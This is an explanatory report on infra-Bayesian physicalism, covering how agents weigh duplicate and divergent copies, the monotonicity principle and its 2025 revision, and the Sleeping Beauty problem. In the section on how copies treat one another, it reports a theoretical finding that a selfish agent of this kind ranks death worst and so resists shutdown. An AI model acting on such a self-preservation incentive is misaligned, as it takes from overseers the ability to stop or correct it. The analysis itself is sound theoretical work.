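Bostrom and infra-Bayesian physicalism both use counterfactual tests. Bostrom changes the input to one half of the machine and checks whether the other half follows. Kosoy and Appel instead change the program's output, which changes every run of it at once, so their test cannot distinguish two runs. Their theory also doesn't need fractions of a mind. If a machine displays a program's output with probability 0.85 and a random symbol otherwise, the bridge transform assigns a probability of at most 0.15 to the program not running.

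The wires therefore don't settle which of the two views is right. Bostrom argues for Duplication from the ethical and epistemological consequences of denying it, and he suggests that these consequences are part of what the thesis means. By that standard, a physicalist agent sides with Unification, so his objections apply to it.

One objection is about pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no agony, and torturing someone is no worse than harmless if a brain somewhere else is already in the resulting state. A physicalist agent whose loss function looks at the program of each suffering person does reach this conclusion, since a second run of the program leaves its loss unchanged. (Under the 2021 monotonicity principle, even the first run could not make things worse. The 2025 revision dropped that requirement.)

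But a loss function can depend on larger programs. Kosoy and Appel discuss an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across it. A game with ten identical gliders is a different computation from a game with one, so this agent prefers the game with ten, although it wouldn't care if the universe ran the same game twice. An agent could similarly judge the program for a whole hospital ward, so that two identical patients in pain could be worse than one. Kosoy and Appel don't draw this conclusion, but it considerably weakens Bostrom's objection. The problem of thick wires would return as a question about values, because whoever writes the loss function would have to decide what counts as two patients.

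Bostrom's next objection concerns an infinite universe, where chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could cause or prevent any experience, because all of them would exist anyway. Kosoy and Appel accept something close to this, writing that hypotheses with too many copies of the agent usually have little influence on its policy, because "whatever you do, everything happens anyway". The agent therefore acts on the hypotheses under which its choices matter. There are exceptions that Kosoy and Appel call contrived, such as an agent that cares only about its own actions. Its choices still matter, because its program has just one output on each history however large the universe is.

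The objection about evidence is harder to answer. In a universe large enough to contain freak observers, some will measure the cosmic microwave background at 2.7 kelvin whatever its actual temperature. Bostrom argues that this reading is still good evidence because it is far more common if the temperature really is 2.7 kelvin. Unification removes that difference in frequency, because it allows only one of each exact experience. A physicalist agent has the same difficulty, since such a universe runs the agent's program on that reading whether or not the reading is correct.

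Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, describes how this problem affects a proposal by Radford Neal, who asks only how probable it is that at least one person with one's exact evidence exists. Neal hoped that the universe is too small to contain every observation, but Tomasik finds his case for this unconvincing. The physicalist agent can act as if the universe were small without believing that it is. By its own standards it loses almost nothing by doing so, because its choices would hardly matter in a universe that contained everything. This argument gives the agent a reason for action, but it is little help to a cosmologist who wants to know the temperature of an infinite universe.

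Bostrom also points out that Unification would make experience depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. This isn't a problem for the physicalist agent, because the theory only requires determining whether the universe runs the program, not which of two brains is responsible for an experience.

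### Duplication, teleportation and deletion

The definitions also give answers to some old puzzles about copying people, which Kosoy and Appel do not work through.

Suppose someone offers to start a second server that will run the agent on exactly the same inputs as the first. The agent has no reason to want a second copy for its own sake, but it may want a backup in case the first server fails. If each server independently has a 1/2 chance of working when the next room comes into view, the second raises the agent's chance of seeing the room from 1/2 to 3/4.

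Teleportation is harmless to the agent. If a machine scans the agent, destroys it and rebuilds it on Mars an hour later, the agent's history continues from where it stopped, with a red desert as the next observation. When Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity that the theory requires of real memories, Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical. What happens in between adds nothing to the sequence of actions and observations, so the sequence is unbroken. The same reasoning applies to the trip to Mars. If the machine fails to destroy the original, there are two runs of one history, which become divergent copies when one sees the desert and the other sees the inside of the scanning booth.

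Logical continuity requires the universe to run every earlier stage of a history, but not in the same place or even in the right order. Oddly, if chance assembled a brain with a complete set of memories, and somebody in another galaxy had lived through all of those events, the memories would count as real.

The agent loses only a backup when a duplicate is deleted, as long as the two servers would have gone on receiving the same inputs. But if the operator sends a warning to the server that is about to be switched off, the duplicate on it becomes a divergent copy, with its own history that ends when the power goes. Whether that ending is a loss depends on how the agent weighs what happens to divergent copies.

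### A difference of one pixel

The main objection to ignoring duplicates is that a tiny difference between them changes how many copies count. If two duplicates are in identical red rooms and a single pixel changes in the image that one of them receives, the agent's program runs on two different inputs, and the duplicates count as two copies instead of one. Neither could notice the difference, so it is hard to believe that it matters so much.

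Real cameras are noisy, so two robots in matching rooms would almost never receive the same image, and the claim that duplicates don't count would rarely apply to them. It would apply mainly to programs in identical virtual worlds, where the programs stay identical for as long as they run. Even there, anyone could make ten duplicates count separately by giving each a different random number.

Counting two inputs as the same when they are close enough doesn't help, because we could turn a red image into a green one by changing one pixel at a time. If each image counted as the same as the next, the red and green images would count as the same too.

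A more promising idea, from Tomasik, is to define the difference by behaviour. In his example, Bob and Joe have identical perceptions except for a little yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision. The early visual part of Bob's brain processes the duck, but it never reaches his higher thoughts. Tomasik considers the two men subjectively indistinguishable at that moment. A physicalist agent might likewise merge two inputs if its program would respond to them in the same way, now and later.

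However, Kosoy and Appel's definitions use the exact sequence of observations, and this change would be awkward. If every hypothesis assumed that the program responds the same way to both inputs, any policy that treated them differently would conflict with all the hypotheses. Such a policy would have an expected loss of 0, which is the same fault that makes an agent prefer an action it is certain not to take. To avoid this, we would have to forbid such policies, which amounts to giving the agent a coarser camera. One copy would still become two at the smallest difference the coarser camera could detect.

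Another possible reply is that whether a program runs can be probabilistic. Kosoy and Appel proved that when all the sets involved are finite, a small change in a hypothesis only slightly changes what the bridge transform implies. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the pixel differs, there is a 1 per cent chance of a second copy. This smooths out the agent's expectations, but there are still two copies when the pixel is certain to differ.

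Continuity also fails for infinite sets, as Kosoy and Appel note with regret. Suppose a program's output moves a needle slightly left or slightly right on a continuous dial. The universe runs the program however small the movement is, but need not run it if the movement is exactly zero. This sudden jump concerns whether there is a copy at all, not whether there are one or two.

The best reply is that the number of copies may jump while the loss barely changes. Suppose a selfish agent assigns a loss of 0.30 to one history and 0.31 to another that differs by one pixel. Under the best-off-copy rule of 2021, which uses the loss of the copy that fares best, adding the second history to the first leaves the loss at 0.30. But the reply depends on the rule. An agent that gains one unit for every distinct copy would gain one unit from ten duplicates but ten units if each run used different random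 numbers, so it would have an incentive to generate random numbers.

The last two replies draw on work by Kosoy and Appel, who have not themselves used it against this objection. Kosoy's statements to Filan fit best with accepting the jump, since Kosoy counts runs on different inputs as different copies and sets no minimum on how different the inputs must be. Under this rule, the number of copies depends on the resolution of the agent's camera. But a digital agent can at least apply the rule exactly, because two strings of bits are either the same or not, whereas Bostrom's insulation can be more or less complete.

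## How does the agent weigh the fortunes of its different copies?

An agent's copies may diverge, and some may fare better than others. The agent still has to assign a single loss to the whole universe, so it needs a rule for combining their outcomes. Under the rule Kosoy and Appel gave in 2021, a selfish agent's loss is the loss of whichever copy fares best.

This rule was chosen to satisfy the monotonicity principle, a constraint that running more programs can never make things worse for the agent. Ogren and Kosoy removed the constraint in 2025, so the agent can now use other rules.

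### The best-off copy

A selfish agent cares only about its own actions and observations. Its loss function assigns a number to every complete life, a sequence of actions and observations that runs to a fixed final step. A Cartesian agent can use these numbers directly because it lives exactly one complete life, whereas a physicalist agent may live several, only part of one, or none.

Definition 3.1 of the 2021 post turns the numbers into a loss for the whole universe:

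1. List the experienced histories, which are those that the agent really lived through.
2. For each one, find the complete life that continues it and has the highest loss.
3. Take the lowest of these losses.

In symbols, L_phys(y, α) = min_h max_d L(d), where h ranges over the experienced histories and d over the complete lives that begin with h. The experienced histories include the early stages of a life, but these don't affect the minimum. A longer history leaves fewer possible continuations, so its worst continuation is never worse than that of an earlier stage.

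Suppose a life has two steps: the agent sees a red or a green room, and then hears either music or an alarm. Red followed by music has a loss of 2, green followed by music has a loss of 7, and the alarm makes the loss 10 in either room. The universe contains one room of each colour, and music is due to play in both.

| What happens | Red copy | Green copy | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies hear the music | 2 | 7 | 2 |
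| The red copy stops before the music | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| The green copy stops before the music | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Both copies stop before the music | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If someone switches off the red copy early, its history ends at "red". The copy is then scored by the worst continuation of that history, which is the alarm, so its loss is 10 even though no alarm was going to sound. The green copy is now the best off, so the agent's loss rises from 2 to 7. Switching off the green copy instead leaves the agent's loss at 2.

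A copy that has stopped can still be the best off. If the alarm in the red room were only a mild nuisance, the interrupted red copy would have a loss of 5. That is lower than the green copy's 7, so the agent's loss would be 5.

The formula gives no value for a universe that never runs the agent, because the list of histories is then empty. The natural convention is to assign such a universe the highest loss any life can have, which is 10 here.

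### How the copies treat one another

Kosoy and Appel conclude from the rule that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, which makes it hard to get such an agent to shut down. They also conclude that creating another copy never hurts, because adding a number to a list can't raise its minimum. The first conclusion needs qualifying, since the table shows that the agent doesn't mind the death of a copy as long as a better-off one survives elsewhere.

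One consequence of the rule that they do not discuss is that worse-off copies will make sacrifices for the best-off one. Suppose the green copy can lower the red copy's loss from 2 to 1 by raising its own from 7 to 10. It will do so, because the lowest loss among the copies falls from 2 to 1. The red copy will not raise its own loss from 2 to 3 to bring the green copy's down from 7 to 4, because the minimum would rise to 3. The agent is selfish on behalf of its program, so its policy may leave an individual copy worse off.

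The rule also treats copying differently from chance. If a fair coin decides whether an agent in a red room hears the music or the alarm, the agent's expected loss is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. If a machine copies the agent and plays the music to one copy and the alarm to the other, the agent's loss is 2. To replace the coin with the machine, the agent would accept up to 4 extra units of loss for the copy that hears the music.

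More troublingly, the agent can end up acting on a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely. Suppose the green room has two buttons and the agent has two hypotheses:

- With probability 0.99 there are two rooms. The red copy has a loss of 2. The green copy gets 3 if it presses the left button and 7 if it presses the right.
- With probability 0.01 there is only the green room. The left button gives a loss of 7 and the right button gives 6.

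Pressing left on green scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 7 = 2.05, and pressing right scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 6 = 2.04. So the agent presses right, which gives the green copy a loss of 7 instead of 3 in the universe that the agent considers nearly certain. In that universe the red copy is better off than the green copy whichever button the green copy presses, so only the unlikely hypothesis affects the choice. This result seems a good reason to look for another rule.

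### Why more programs could never make things worse

The monotonicity principle in the 2021 theory allowed few other rules. Applied to the two rooms, it means that having one room is no worse than having neither, and having both is no worse than having one. The best-off-copy rule obeys the principle because running more programs can only add experienced histories or lengthen existing ones.

Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man living a fun life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. A physicalist agent could not want the first program to run and the second not to run.

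The principle comes from the original bridge transform, which never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy suggested to Filan that something below the level of quantum fields might, for all we know, encode many suffering humans. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it always plans as if any program it dislikes is running.

Suppose that an agent assigns a loss of 5 to a program that simulates a person in pain, and 0 to the absence of that program. It can switch off the only computer known to run the program, but doing so adds 1 to its loss. Its worst-case loss is 5 if it does nothing and 6 if it switches the computer off, because the program might still be running somewhere out of sight. The agent therefore never switches the computer off, and the loss it assigns to the program has no effect on what it does.

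Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this as Proposition 3.1. They replace each value of any loss function with the highest value the function takes when at least the same programs are running. This doesn't change the worst-case expected loss for any belief that the original transform can produce. In the example, the replacement raises the loss for the program's absence from 0 to 5. The new loss function always obeys the monotonicity principle, so they conclude we might as well require the principle from the start.

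An agent that obeys the principle can still care about suffering to some extent. It could assign a loss of 10 to an empty universe, 8 to a universe with one miserable life and 1 to a universe with one happy life. This agent would try hard to turn a miserable life into a happy one, but it would rather create a miserable life than leave the universe empty. A universe with both lives could have a loss no higher than 1, so the agent could not treat adding the miserable life to the happy one as making things worse.

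Kosoy and Appel expected that an AI following the principle while pursuing its user's goals would produce an outcome close to what the user wanted in all probable scenarios. One exception is a choice between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they thought that something must already have gone terribly wrong for those to be the only options.

The AI could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. It would usually have no incentive to do this, but if it served several users, it might build a separate world for each. One user's world might then contain things that another would regard as atrocities.

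### Four responses to the oddity

Human preferences seem to conflict with the principle, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy later called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

The first suggestion is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors faced no evolutionary pressure to be physicalists, and people took centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. We may therefore need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might have to supplement each physical hypothesis with a "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will experience being.

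This would explain why people don't feel reassured that some other copy of them is doing well. But it has a serious drawback, because SSA and SIA are rival answers to much the same question about which copy one is. If human values need such a theory, the physicalist has avoided the dispute between SSA and SIA only for agents unlike us.

Alternatively, the formalism may be flawed. Kosoy and Appel mention a "cheap" repair that keeps only the most extreme results of the bridge transform, those in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 revision is a more careful version of the same repair.

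Another suggestion is that an agent can never be sure what death will be like, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it will rank death above the worst outcome. Apparent preferences for death over a terrible life could then really be beliefs about what follows death.

Suppose the worst possible loss is 10, death without an afterlife has that loss, and the agent assigns probability q to an afterlife with a loss of 4. Death then has an expected loss of 10 − 6q, so the agent prefers it to a life with a loss of 9 only if q is greater than 1/6. Many people who would choose death over prolonged torture give an afterlife a much lower probability, so the appeal to an afterlife probably misdescribes them unless the torture is very close to the worst possible outcome.

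The remaining response, which Kosoy and Appel ranked last, is to accept the principle and its consequences. We would then have to say that adding a life could never make the universe worse, whatever that life contained.

### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing what counts as a hypothesis. A computationalist hypothesis is a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), so it describes computations directly and leaves out the physical state. It must meet two conditions that closely resemble those of the bridge transform. First, y must again belong to α wherever a contribution has weight. Second, if we apply any replacement rule to a contribution in the set, with the same deletions as before, the result must also be in the set.

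The second condition prevents a hypothesis from assigning certainty to a program's output unless the program runs. In Ogren and Kosoy's example, a hypothesis cannot assign certainty to 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes 7 × 9. The conditions also guarantee that if one program starts only when a second program with two possible outputs returns 0, the second program runs as well.

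Neither condition requires a hypothesis to allow for extra programs running. The original transform's results always included even the extreme case in which α contains only y and every program runs.

To get a computationalist hypothesis from a theory of physics, Ogren and Kosoy define the conservative bridge transform. They call the original one "liberal". The conservative transform works as follows:

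1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, which are those that we cannot change by enlarging α or adding weight without leaving the set.
3. Apply every replacement rule to these contributions, again deleting any weight on a y outside α.
4. Add all averages and limits of the results, and every contribution that we can obtain by lowering weights.

The hypothesis still includes the physical states at this point, and ignoring them leaves a computationalist hypothesis. In Kosoy's informal description, a program runs only if the physical hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

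In the earlier universe with a single red room, where the agent raises its left hand, the liberal transform allows α to be {LL, LR} or either of its one-member subsets, so the agent cannot rule out a copy in a green room. The conservative transform allows only {LL, LR}, so the agent is sure it has no such copy. The conservative transform also gives the agent that dislikes the program in pain a reason to switch off the only known computer running it. Doing so reduces the agent's loss from 5 to 1, as long as its hypothesis gives no other reason for the program to run.

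In the 2021 post, a selfish agent with several copies cares only about its best-off copy. Kosoy and Appel called this rule "somewhat arbitrary", and Kosoy has explained that a sum over programs was also possible, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. Ogren and Kosoy say that such an agent can now have many kinds of loss function, but they slightly overstate the old restriction when they say that monotonicity allowed no other rule.

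### What the revision loses

If we make a hypothesis more precise by removing some of its contributions, the liberal transform never produces a new possibility about which programs run. Ogren and Kosoy give a small example in which the conservative transform does.

Let Γ have two members, 1 and 2, which we can read as the two possible outputs of a single program. There is only one physical state, so nothing physical depends on the output. Compare two hypotheses:

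- The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The conservative transform then gives α = {1, 2}, so the program does not run.
- The agent is certain that the output is 1. The conservative transform then gives α = {1}, so the program runs.

The second hypothesis is a more precise version of the first, yet implies something the first excluded. The liberal transform avoids this because it already allows α to be {1} under the first hypothesis.

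This flaw can affect the behaviour of an agent with preferences about programs. Suppose a program simulates someone in pain. If the agent becomes certain of the program's output, the program counts as running and the agent's loss rises, although the physical state is the same, so the agent has a reason to remain ignorant of the output. Ogren and Kosoy welcome a milder form of this behaviour, in which an agent that wants to avoid harming simulated people uses rough estimates instead of a detailed simulation. They admit that trying to avoid such harm may interfere with learning.

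A more detailed description of physics causes a similar problem. A hypothesis that describes a room in terms of tables and chairs may imply that the agent has no second copy, while a description of the same room in terms of atoms may reveal one. An agent using the conservative transform would have been confident, wrongly, that there was no second copy, whereas the liberal transform would have allowed for one.

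Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle captures a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it cannot become confident from experience that a program is not running, which restricts what anyone can prove about how well it learns. The agent's new confidence that it has no other copies therefore comes from its initial hypotheses. Determining whether that is harmless requires a learning theory for physicalist agents, and Ogren and Kosoy describe the lack of one as the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

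### Best-off copy, sum or average

Ogren and Kosoy do not list the new rules a selfish agent might use, but two obvious candidates are adding up the copies' losses and averaging them. These two rules and the 2021 rule can lead to different bets when the number of copies is uncertain.

To state the rules exactly, count one copy for each experienced history that no longer experienced history continues. This way a long life counts once, however many stages it has, and duplicates also count once because they share a history. Give each copy the loss of its worst continuation, as in Definition 3.1. (The 2025 theory would also permit a lower loss for a life cut short.) If the losses of the n copies are ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, then:

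- The best-off-copy rule gives the smallest of them.
- The sum over distinct histories gives ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ, or 0 if there are no copies.
- The average over distinct histories gives (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n. If there are no copies, it needs a separate convention.

| Rule | Red copy only | Both copies | Does it obey monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Sum | 2 | 9 | If no life has a loss above 0 |
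| Average | 2 | 4.5 | Only if, for a given policy, every life has the same loss |

The sum obeys the principle only if every new copy contributes zero or less. The current losses are all positive, so the sum violates it. An agent that used this sum would prefer not to exist, since non-existence has a loss of 0 and even the best life, red with music, has a loss of 2. We could subtract 10 from the loss of every life, which makes red with music −8, green with music −3 and the alarm 0. The sum then obeys the principle, because no life is worse than non-existence.

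Subtracting 10 from every loss doesn't change the choices of an agent that always has exactly one copy, but it can reverse them if the number of copies varies and the agent sums their losses. After the subtraction, the agent would prefer three distinct lives with losses of −3 each, a total of −9, to a single life with a loss of −8. Anyone who chooses the sum must therefore decide how good a life has to be before it is better than no life. The other two rules don't raise this question for an agent that is sure to have at least one copy.

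Using the copies' average loss fails because adding a copy that is worse off than the existing ones raises the average. For example, adding the green copy to the red one raises it from 2 to 4.5. To prevent this, the green life would have to be at least as good as the red one. But the universe could instead begin with the green copy and add the red, so the red life would also have to be at least as good as the green. The two losses must therefore be equal, and the same argument applies to any two lives that the agent could lead under one policy. Such an agent would be indifferent to what it observed, so in practice the average can be used only after the 2025 revision.

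In return, averaging the copies' losses removes the odd preference for copying over chance. If one copy hears the music and another hears the alarm, the average loss is 6, the same as the expected loss if a fair coin had decided between them. Counting only the best-off copy gives 2, and summing the losses gives 12.

However, both the average and the sum can change a great deal if duplicates receive different random numbers. With ten such duplicates of the red copy and one green copy, the average falls from 4.5 to (10 × 2 + 7)/11, or about 2.45, and the sum rises from 9 to 27. The best-off-copy rule gives 2 in both cases.

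## What does a physicalist agent do in the Sleeping Beauty problem?

An agent's rule for combining the losses of its copies affects how it bets when the number of copies depends on chance. The best-known case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening feels the same, and she knows the whole plan beforehand. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

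*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made the problem famous. It credits the name to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and the idea to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The problem has the same structure as the white rooms, with two awakenings in place of ten observers. In a variant called the incubator, there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the coin toss determines whether one or two people are created in identical rooms.

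### The case for a half and the case for a third

Halfers say Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2. They argue that she learns nothing new by waking, since she already knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once. Thirders point out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday.

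1. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day. So the two tails situations are equally likely.
2. The researchers have to wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and should give heads 1/2. So heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday.
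3. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and heads gets 1/3.

Elga accepts that his conclusion violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that if you are sure what a well-informed, clear-headed future self will believe, you should believe it already. On Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2 while being certain that on Monday she will give it 1/3, although in between she will learn nothing about the coin and nothing will go wrong with her mind. Elga explains the change by saying that the date has become relevant to her credence in heads. On waking, she gives heads 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is a weighted average of the two.

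Halfers have a problem when Beauty learns that it is Monday. If she gave heads 1/2 and split the rest evenly between the two tails days, she must now raise heads to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" say 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but as Barlow points out, they have to redefine conditional probability. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard answers and proposes a hybrid that is meant to keep the attractions of each. Barlow cites a review by the mathematician Peter Winkler which suggests that most philosophers are thirders, although the literature gives a different impression.

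### Why her bets do not reveal her credence

Making Beauty bet does not settle what her credence in tails should be. Suppose that at every awakening she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants the largest total winnings. The most she should pay depends both on her credence and on whether she takes into account that she will buy twice if the coin landed tails.

| Credence in tails | Counts only the purchase in front of her | Counts both purchases on tails |
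|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 2/3 | £0.67 | £0.80 |

She maximises her expected total by buying at any price up to two thirds of a pound. At a price of x, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, which averages 1 − 3x/2. A halfer who counts both purchases gets this right, and so does a thirder who counts one. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that you generally can't tell such pairs apart by what they do.

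The thirder who counts both purchases can lose money however the coin lands, because she has allowed for the second awakening twice. She would buy at 78p, losing 78p on heads and gaining 44p on tails. On Sunday, when her credence is still 1/2, she would also accept a bet that wins 61p on heads and loses 60p on tails. Together the bets lose 17p on heads and 16p on tails. The forum discussion *Anthropics* makes the general point that SIA needs a decision theory in which an agent controls only its own choice, whereas SSA with the narrowest reference class needs one in which the agent chooses for all of its exact copies.

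### How anthropic decision theory sets the price

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here and tries to find the right decisions without it. His theory, ADT, uses the ordinary chances of the coin, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that her copies will decide alike. Three principles take the place of a credence about where she is:

- **Consistency over time.** Beauty can commit her later selves to a decision, as long as they will remember the commitment and share her preferences.
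- **Irrelevant outside details.** If two problems offer identical agents the same choices with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents decide alike, however the problems came about.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** If two problems allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination is worth the same to each agent, the agents decide alike.

If Beauty cares about her total gain over all her awakenings, she calculates on Sunday that her expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, as above, and commits to buying at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average over her awakenings, tails is worth 1 − x instead of 2(1 − x). Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she commits to buying below 1/2. The second principle extends both answers to the incubator, where nobody could make a commitment on Sunday. Beauty therefore bets like a thirder if she cares about the total and like a halfer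 if she cares about the average, and we can derive these bets without deciding which credence is correct.

When Beauty uses an average, her limit depends on whom she includes in it. If she also includes n bystanders whom the bet doesn't affect, her limit becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.57 with one, and about 0.65 with ten. Armstrong observes that this is the reference-class problem of SSA in another form. It seems less mysterious here, since we would expect people who care about different populations to make different choices.

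A selfish Beauty, who doesn't care about her other awakening, can't rely on the first principle because her two selves want different things. To distinguish two kinds of selfishness, Armstrong uses the incubator version of the problem and calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with an overall probability of 1/4 for each case, and on tails both do. The table shows what Sleeping Beauty gains if everyone buys at price x.

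| | Chance | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body and is indifferent to a world where somebody just like her exists in her place. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever has her mind if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, when two people have her mind, she cares only about herself. Under the third principle, the physically selfish agent would therefore pay the same price as the total-minded Beauty, and the psychologically selfish agent the same price as the average-minded Beauty.

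In a later example, Armstrong drops this distinction and says that a selfish agent bets as SSA would, which is true only of the psychological kind. He also remarks that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that could change their own definition of it would want to change it.

The three principles cover only agents who are exactly alike. For other agents, ADT uses what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a restriction on the agents' joint decisions that holds if they all believe it. Two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, so their belief is correct. If they believe they will choose differently, both will defect, so that belief is false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. As Armstrong says, this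 definition is incomplete because agents with different interests also need a way to divide the gains.

### Two awakenings, one history

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post doesn't discuss Sleeping Beauty, so the physicalist verdicts below are this report's own derivations from their definitions. Let Beauty be a program that takes "white room" as input and outputs "buy" or "refuse". The hypothesis has a single list of weights, so Proposition 4.1 gives α for each physical state.

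| Physical state | Weight | Largest α |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one purchase | 1/2 | {buy} |
| Heads, one refusal | 1/2 | {refuse} |
| Tails, two purchases | 1/2 | {buy} |
| Tails, two refusals | 1/2 | {refuse} |

A program has only one output on a given input, so Beauty can't buy on one awakening and refuse on the other. The Tuesday awakening duplicates the Monday one, so whatever Beauty does, the same computations run on tails as on heads and α is the same. An agent whose loss depends only on computations therefore can't care how the coin fell.

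Beauty can care about the result once the ticket pays out, because she receives different inputs when she wins and when she loses. Suppose that she immediately gets chocolate worth £1 on tails and none on heads, and that nobody wakes her again after the experiment. On tails, her program runs on "white room, bought, chocolate" on both Monday and Tuesday, but this is still one history. If we treat gains as losses with the sign reversed, buying the ticket at price x is worth 1 − x on tails and −x on heads. The expected gain is 1/2 − x, so Beauty buys if the price is below 1/2.

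This holds whether her loss depends on her best-off copy or on the sum or average over her copies, since there is exactly one distinct copy whether the coin lands heads or tails. A physicalist who adds up her copies' gains therefore pays no more than one who averages them. In Armstrong's terms, the selfish physicalist behaves like a psychologically selfish agent. She could not be physically selfish here, because that would require a preference about which of two bodies runs her program when both receive the same input.

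The limit rises if Beauty later sees her total winnings. Suppose the researchers give the drug only between the two awakenings and hand Beauty an account statement on Wednesday. The statement shows −x on heads and 2(1 − x) on tails. Each statement appears in a single history, "white room, bought, statement", so her expected gain is 1 − 3x/2 and she buys when x is below 2/3. The second purchase now matters because it changes the total she will read.

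In Elga's version, the researchers drug her after every awakening, so on Wednesday she remembers none of them. The Beauty who reads the statement is therefore a divergent copy of the one in the white room. Under the 2021 definition, the forgotten awakening is a life cut short and gets its worst continuation, so it is never better off than Wednesday's Beauty and the limit stays at 2/3. But if it counted as a complete life with a gain of 0, the forgotten Beauty would be the best-off copy on heads. The money lost on heads would then not matter, and the best-off-copy rule would have her buy at any price below £1.

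The same distinction applies to an agent that wants to use its winnings for a cause. If each winning ticket pays for another run of the same happy simulation, Tuesday's ticket adds nothing of value. But it can add value if the tickets pay for two different simulations or one larger one.

Kosoy and Appel make the agent answerable only for histories it really lived through. The drug erases one of Beauty's memories without creating false ones, so her program really ran on everything she remembers from before Tuesday's awakening, and the definition applies to her choice on both days. It is less clear that she could learn under such treatment. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions an uncorrupted memory as one of the assumptions needed for formal guarantees and learning, and no theorem yet establishes how much forgetting an agent can tolerate.

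### Red rooms and green rooms

In another version of the problem, the rooms have colours. On heads, Beauty wakes once, in a red or a green room with equal probability. On tails, she wakes twice, once in each room, in random order. She can see the colour but still doesn't know the day.

The colour makes no difference to thirders, who give heads a probability of 1/3 whichever colour they see. It also makes no difference to halfers who include both awakenings in the reference class, and they stay at 1/2. But a halfer who uses the narrowest class lowers heads from 1/2 to 1/3 on seeing red, because a red awakening is certain to happen on tails and happens only half the time on heads. She would do the same on seeing green.

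For the physicalist, the two tails awakenings are now divergent copies rather than duplicates, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose the ticket costs 60p and pays out in the room, as the chocolate did. A copy that buys gains 40p on tails and loses 60p on heads, while a copy that refuses gains nothing. Beauty has three policies to compare, because if she buys in only one colour, it makes no difference which one she picks.

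| Rule | Buy in both colours | Buy in one colour | Never buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | −£0.10 | **£0.05** | £0 |
| Sum | **£0.10** | £0.05 | £0 |
| Average | −£0.10 | −£0.05 | **£0** |

To check the middle column, suppose she buys only in red rooms. With probability 1/4 the coin lands heads and the room is red, so she loses 60p, which contributes −15p. With probability 1/4 it lands heads and the room is green, which contributes nothing. With probability 1/2 it lands tails, and the red copy gains 40p while the green copy gains 0. The best-off copy's gain and the sum of the gains are both 40p, so by either measure tails contributes 20p and the expected value is 5p. The average gain is 20p, so by that measure tails contributes 10p and the expected value is −5p.

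With the sum, Beauty therefore buys in both rooms at any price below 2/3, while with the average she buys in neither, because her limit is still 1/2. ADT gives the same results for total-minded and average-minded agents. The size of the baseline doesn't matter here, even for the sum, because the number of copies depends on the coin and not on what Beauty does. Adding the same amount to the value of every life would raise the value of all three policies equally.

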